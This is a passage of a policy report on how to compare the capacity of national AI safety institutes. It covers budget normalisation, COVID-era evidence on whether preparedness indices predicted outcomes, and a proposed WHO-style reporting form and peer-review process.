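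The World Internet Conference cautions against reading the sample as "a judgment or ranking of any country's AI governance capacity". It publishes no overall scores, and a "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched by the end of August 2026. The researchers also had an interest in how China was assessed, since they came from Renmin University of China and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

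### What to divide by

With any of these methods, an analyst has to decide whether to adjust for size. The gap between the UK and US budgets, for example, changes greatly depending on what the analyst divides them by. The table uses the market exchange rate and assumes that developers worldwide release 40 leading models a year.

| Divided by | UK | US | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $80.5m | $11.0m | 7.3 to 1 |
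| GDP | £20 per £1m | $0.35 per $1m | About 56 to 1 |
| Leading developers based in the country | $80.5m each | $2.75m each | About 29 to 1 |
| Leading models released worldwide | $2.0m each | $0.28m each | 7.3 to 1 |

The row on developers counts Google DeepMind, which is based in London, as British, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI as American. If Google DeepMind were counted as American because Google owns it, the UK would have no developers, and its figure per developer could not be calculated. Adding Meta would lower the American figure further.

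Dividing by GDP shows how much priority a country gives its institute, rather than the institute's capacity. Dividing by the number of local developers would make sense if each country were responsible for testing its own companies' models, as countries are for inspecting their own nuclear plants. On that view, the US center is much more underfunded than the other, since it has at least four times as many companies to cover.

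For testing capacity, the number of models released worldwide is the best of the three. A model from San Francisco or Beijing can help someone attack a hospital in Leeds as easily as a hospital in Ohio, so both governments face roughly the same list of models. Using this number doesn't change the ratio between the two institutes, but it does affect how each one's measured capacity changes over time. If the number of models doubled and the budgets stayed the same, each institute would have half as much money per model. Facing the same list is also a good argument for dividing the work. If the ten members of the international network shared 40 models equally, each would test only four.

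### Does measured capacity predict performance?

Nobody has shown that an AI safety institute that does better on capacity measures prevents more harm. Researchers have been measuring countries' public health capacity for longer, and COVID-19 gave them a chance to check those measures against what happened.

Two systems were in use when the pandemic began. The World Health Organization (WHO) started its Joint External Evaluation in 2016. Countries volunteer for it, and foreign experts and local officials agree on scores from 1 to 5 for each country's ability to prevent, detect and respond to health threats. The Global Health Security Index, first published in 2019, scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 using public information. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security developed it with the Economist Intelligence Unit.

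Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that countries with higher preparedness scores tended to have more COVID-19 deaths per person. The correlations were weak, at 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the WHO evaluation (0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 a perfect one). Once the researchers allowed for other factors, neither score significantly predicted deaths by July 2020, but the share of people aged 65 or over did. How soon a country detected its first case depended mostly on its air links with China.

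A much larger study, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), compared 177 countries up to September 2021. It adjusted infection rates and the share of infected people who died for factors such as age, altitude and income. It too found no meaningful association between either outcome and twelve preparedness measures, including both systems and their components. However, trust in government, trust in other people and low corruption were associated with lower infection rates.

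#### Adjusting for age and missing deaths

Richer countries usually have higher scores, but they also have older populations and count their dead more completely, which can make a well-prepared country look worse. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) tried to correct for both differences in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, a study of 183 countries. They used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, which depend less on how well a country diagnoses COVID-19. They then divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if its people had died at American rates for their age.

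The correlation between the index and excess deaths was 0.11 before the age adjustment and −0.39 after it, when countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths. The link remained after the researchers allowed for national income. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, a later study, likewise reports no clear link between the index and death rates 300 days into each country's outbreak until the analysis corrected for both missing deaths and age. After both corrections, a 10% higher index score went with a death rate about 10% lower.

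There are good reasons to doubt these results, though they are encouraging for people who build such measures. Ledesma and colleagues did not get the same result with excess-death estimates from the WHO or The Economist. Some of them worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, as the GHS Index website acknowledges, so they were evaluating their own organization's product. The adjustments also can't be the whole explanation, because Bollyky and colleagues corrected for age and under-reporting too. They studied infections and the death rate among infected people separately, rather than total excess deaths as Ledesma and colleagues did.

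The parts of the index that predicted deaths best had little to do with public health. Government effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60 with deaths, while the strength of a country's laboratories had a correlation of only −0.14, which was not statistically significant. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, found something similar in 59 countries. Higher scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link was weaker among rich countries alone and among emerging economies alone. The index may mostly have reflected how wealthy and well run countries were.

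The results also depended on timing and the choice of outcome. Among major EU countries and the UK, Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the correlation between index scores and deaths was 0.52 early in the pandemic and −0.55 by July 2021. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality*, a study of 96 countries, found that the WHO scores predicted COVID-19 outcomes poorly, but that higher scores were associated with lower death rates from other infectious diseases. A measure can work reasonably well for ordinary problems and still fail in an unusual crisis.

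#### The same check for AI

AI safety institutes would be much harder to study in this way. There are only about a dozen, and with 12 cases a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant by the usual test. A correlation as strong as the −0.39 in the health study would probably go undetected. Better counting would be a problem here too, because a skilled institute finds more faults, which could make the models it tests look less safe.

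A more practical check would follow individual models after their release. When somebody discovers a serious fault in one, an independent reviewer could check whether the institutes that tested the model before release had found it. After 20 or 30 such faults, the reviewer could say something about which institutes miss the most, provided they had similar access and time. Institutes would need to keep dated records of their private findings and let the reviewer see them.

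### A reporting form and peer review

Much of the difficulty in comparing institutes comes from figures that cover different periods or different groups of people. Having every institute in the network fill in the same form once a year would remove a lot of that difficulty.

| Part of the form | What an institute would report |
|---|---|
| Mandate | Current tasks, dates of any changes, share of staff time spent on safety testing |
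| Money | Actual spending, split into in-house and pass-through, with gifts in kind listed separately |
| People | Full-time equivalents in each specialism, secondees, departures |
| Access | For each developer, the versions it provided, how long before release, and any limits on publication |
| Computing power | GPU hours by type of chip, and whether the institute owned, rented or borrowed them |
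| Tests | Number completed and number published, by type of risk |
| Standard tasks | The last time the institute completed each of a few agreed tasks, and how many days it took |

The form would need to cover the same 12-month period for every institute. It should also have separate entries for "none", "not known" and "secret", because an outsider can't tell which of the three a blank means. Secret answers could go in an annex that only other institutes see.

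A form still relies on honest and careful answers, so somebody has to check them. The WHO's *Joint external evaluation tool* (2022) describes a process that AI institutes could copy. The country scores itself in 19 areas and supplies documents as evidence. Foreign experts study the answers, visit, and discuss each score with local experts until they agree. The country reviews a draft, and the WHO then publishes the report. The WHO recommends repeating the evaluation every four to five years.

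Even a small country can manage these visits. WHO's *Joint external evaluation of the International Health Regulations (2005) core capacities* for Vanuatu describes a June 2025 visit in which 11 experts from nine countries and eight organizations covered all 19 areas in a week. An AI institute has far fewer areas to examine, so four or five visitors might be enough.

The visitors should watch the institute work as well as read its documents. They could give its testers an unfamiliar open-weight model on Monday and ask for a basic cyber assessment by Friday. They could also pick one published report at random and check its conclusions against the original logs. Proficiency tests would complement the visit by comparing results, but they wouldn't reveal whether the institute depends on a single tester who may soon leave.

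The WHO's five levels would need little change:

1. The institute has no capacity for the task.
2. It is still developing the capacity.
3. It can do the task, but future funding is not secure.
4. It can do the task and has secure funding for a few years.
5. It can sustain the work and helps at least one other country.

Each institute would get a separate level for each kind of risk. An institute can't move up a level until it has everything the lower levels require, so strengths can't offset weaknesses within an area. In cyber testing, the US center might stop at level 3 because Congress sets its budget one year at a time. The UK institute might reach level 5 because its funding runs to 2030 and it shares its cyber ranges and software.

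Other people would probably average the levels anyway. Haider and colleagues point out that the WHO evaluation was not meant for comparing countries. Politicians still used it for that, and an outside group turned its 19 areas into a "ReadyScore" from 0 to 100. The network should expect the same and explain in each report why an average would mislead.

#### Who might resist

Small institutes could reasonably object to the burden. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that cooperation takes staff time, capacity and possibly money. If five people spent two weeks preparing for and hosting a visit, an institute with 15 technical staff would have a third of its team away from testing for that time. A shorter form and a visit only every four years would help.

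Governments may have less respectable reasons to refuse. A minister who has called a new institute "world-leading" won't want foreign experts to publish a score as low as 2 for it. The Trump administration, which has already restricted what the US center publishes, seems especially unlikely to agree. Security agencies in other countries would also worry about visitors seeing their networks.

Developers could also object, because an institute's records may contain details of unreleased models and of safeguards that don't yet work. A company that trusts British testers may not trust visitors from nine other governments. The visitors could look at the dates and terms of access without seeing the models, but companies would still have to agree to let institutes disclose the terms.

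The strongest institutes have the least to gain from peer review, since they already have good reputations and would supply many of the reviewers. Reviewers may also mark leniently, because the ten members of the network know one another well and a reviewer may be reviewed the next year. Including a few reviewers from outside the network, such as university researchers or experts from the laboratories that run physical proficiency tests, would make lenient marking harder.

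Poor countries accept the WHO's visits partly because a credible list of weaknesses helps them attract donors. AI institutes would need a similar reward. A small institute could use a good report to persuade a developer to share an unreleased model, or a bad one to argue for a larger budget. The UK institute coordinates the network, so it could volunteer for the first visit. Other governments would find it harder to call the process a trap for weak institutes if the largest one had gone through it first.
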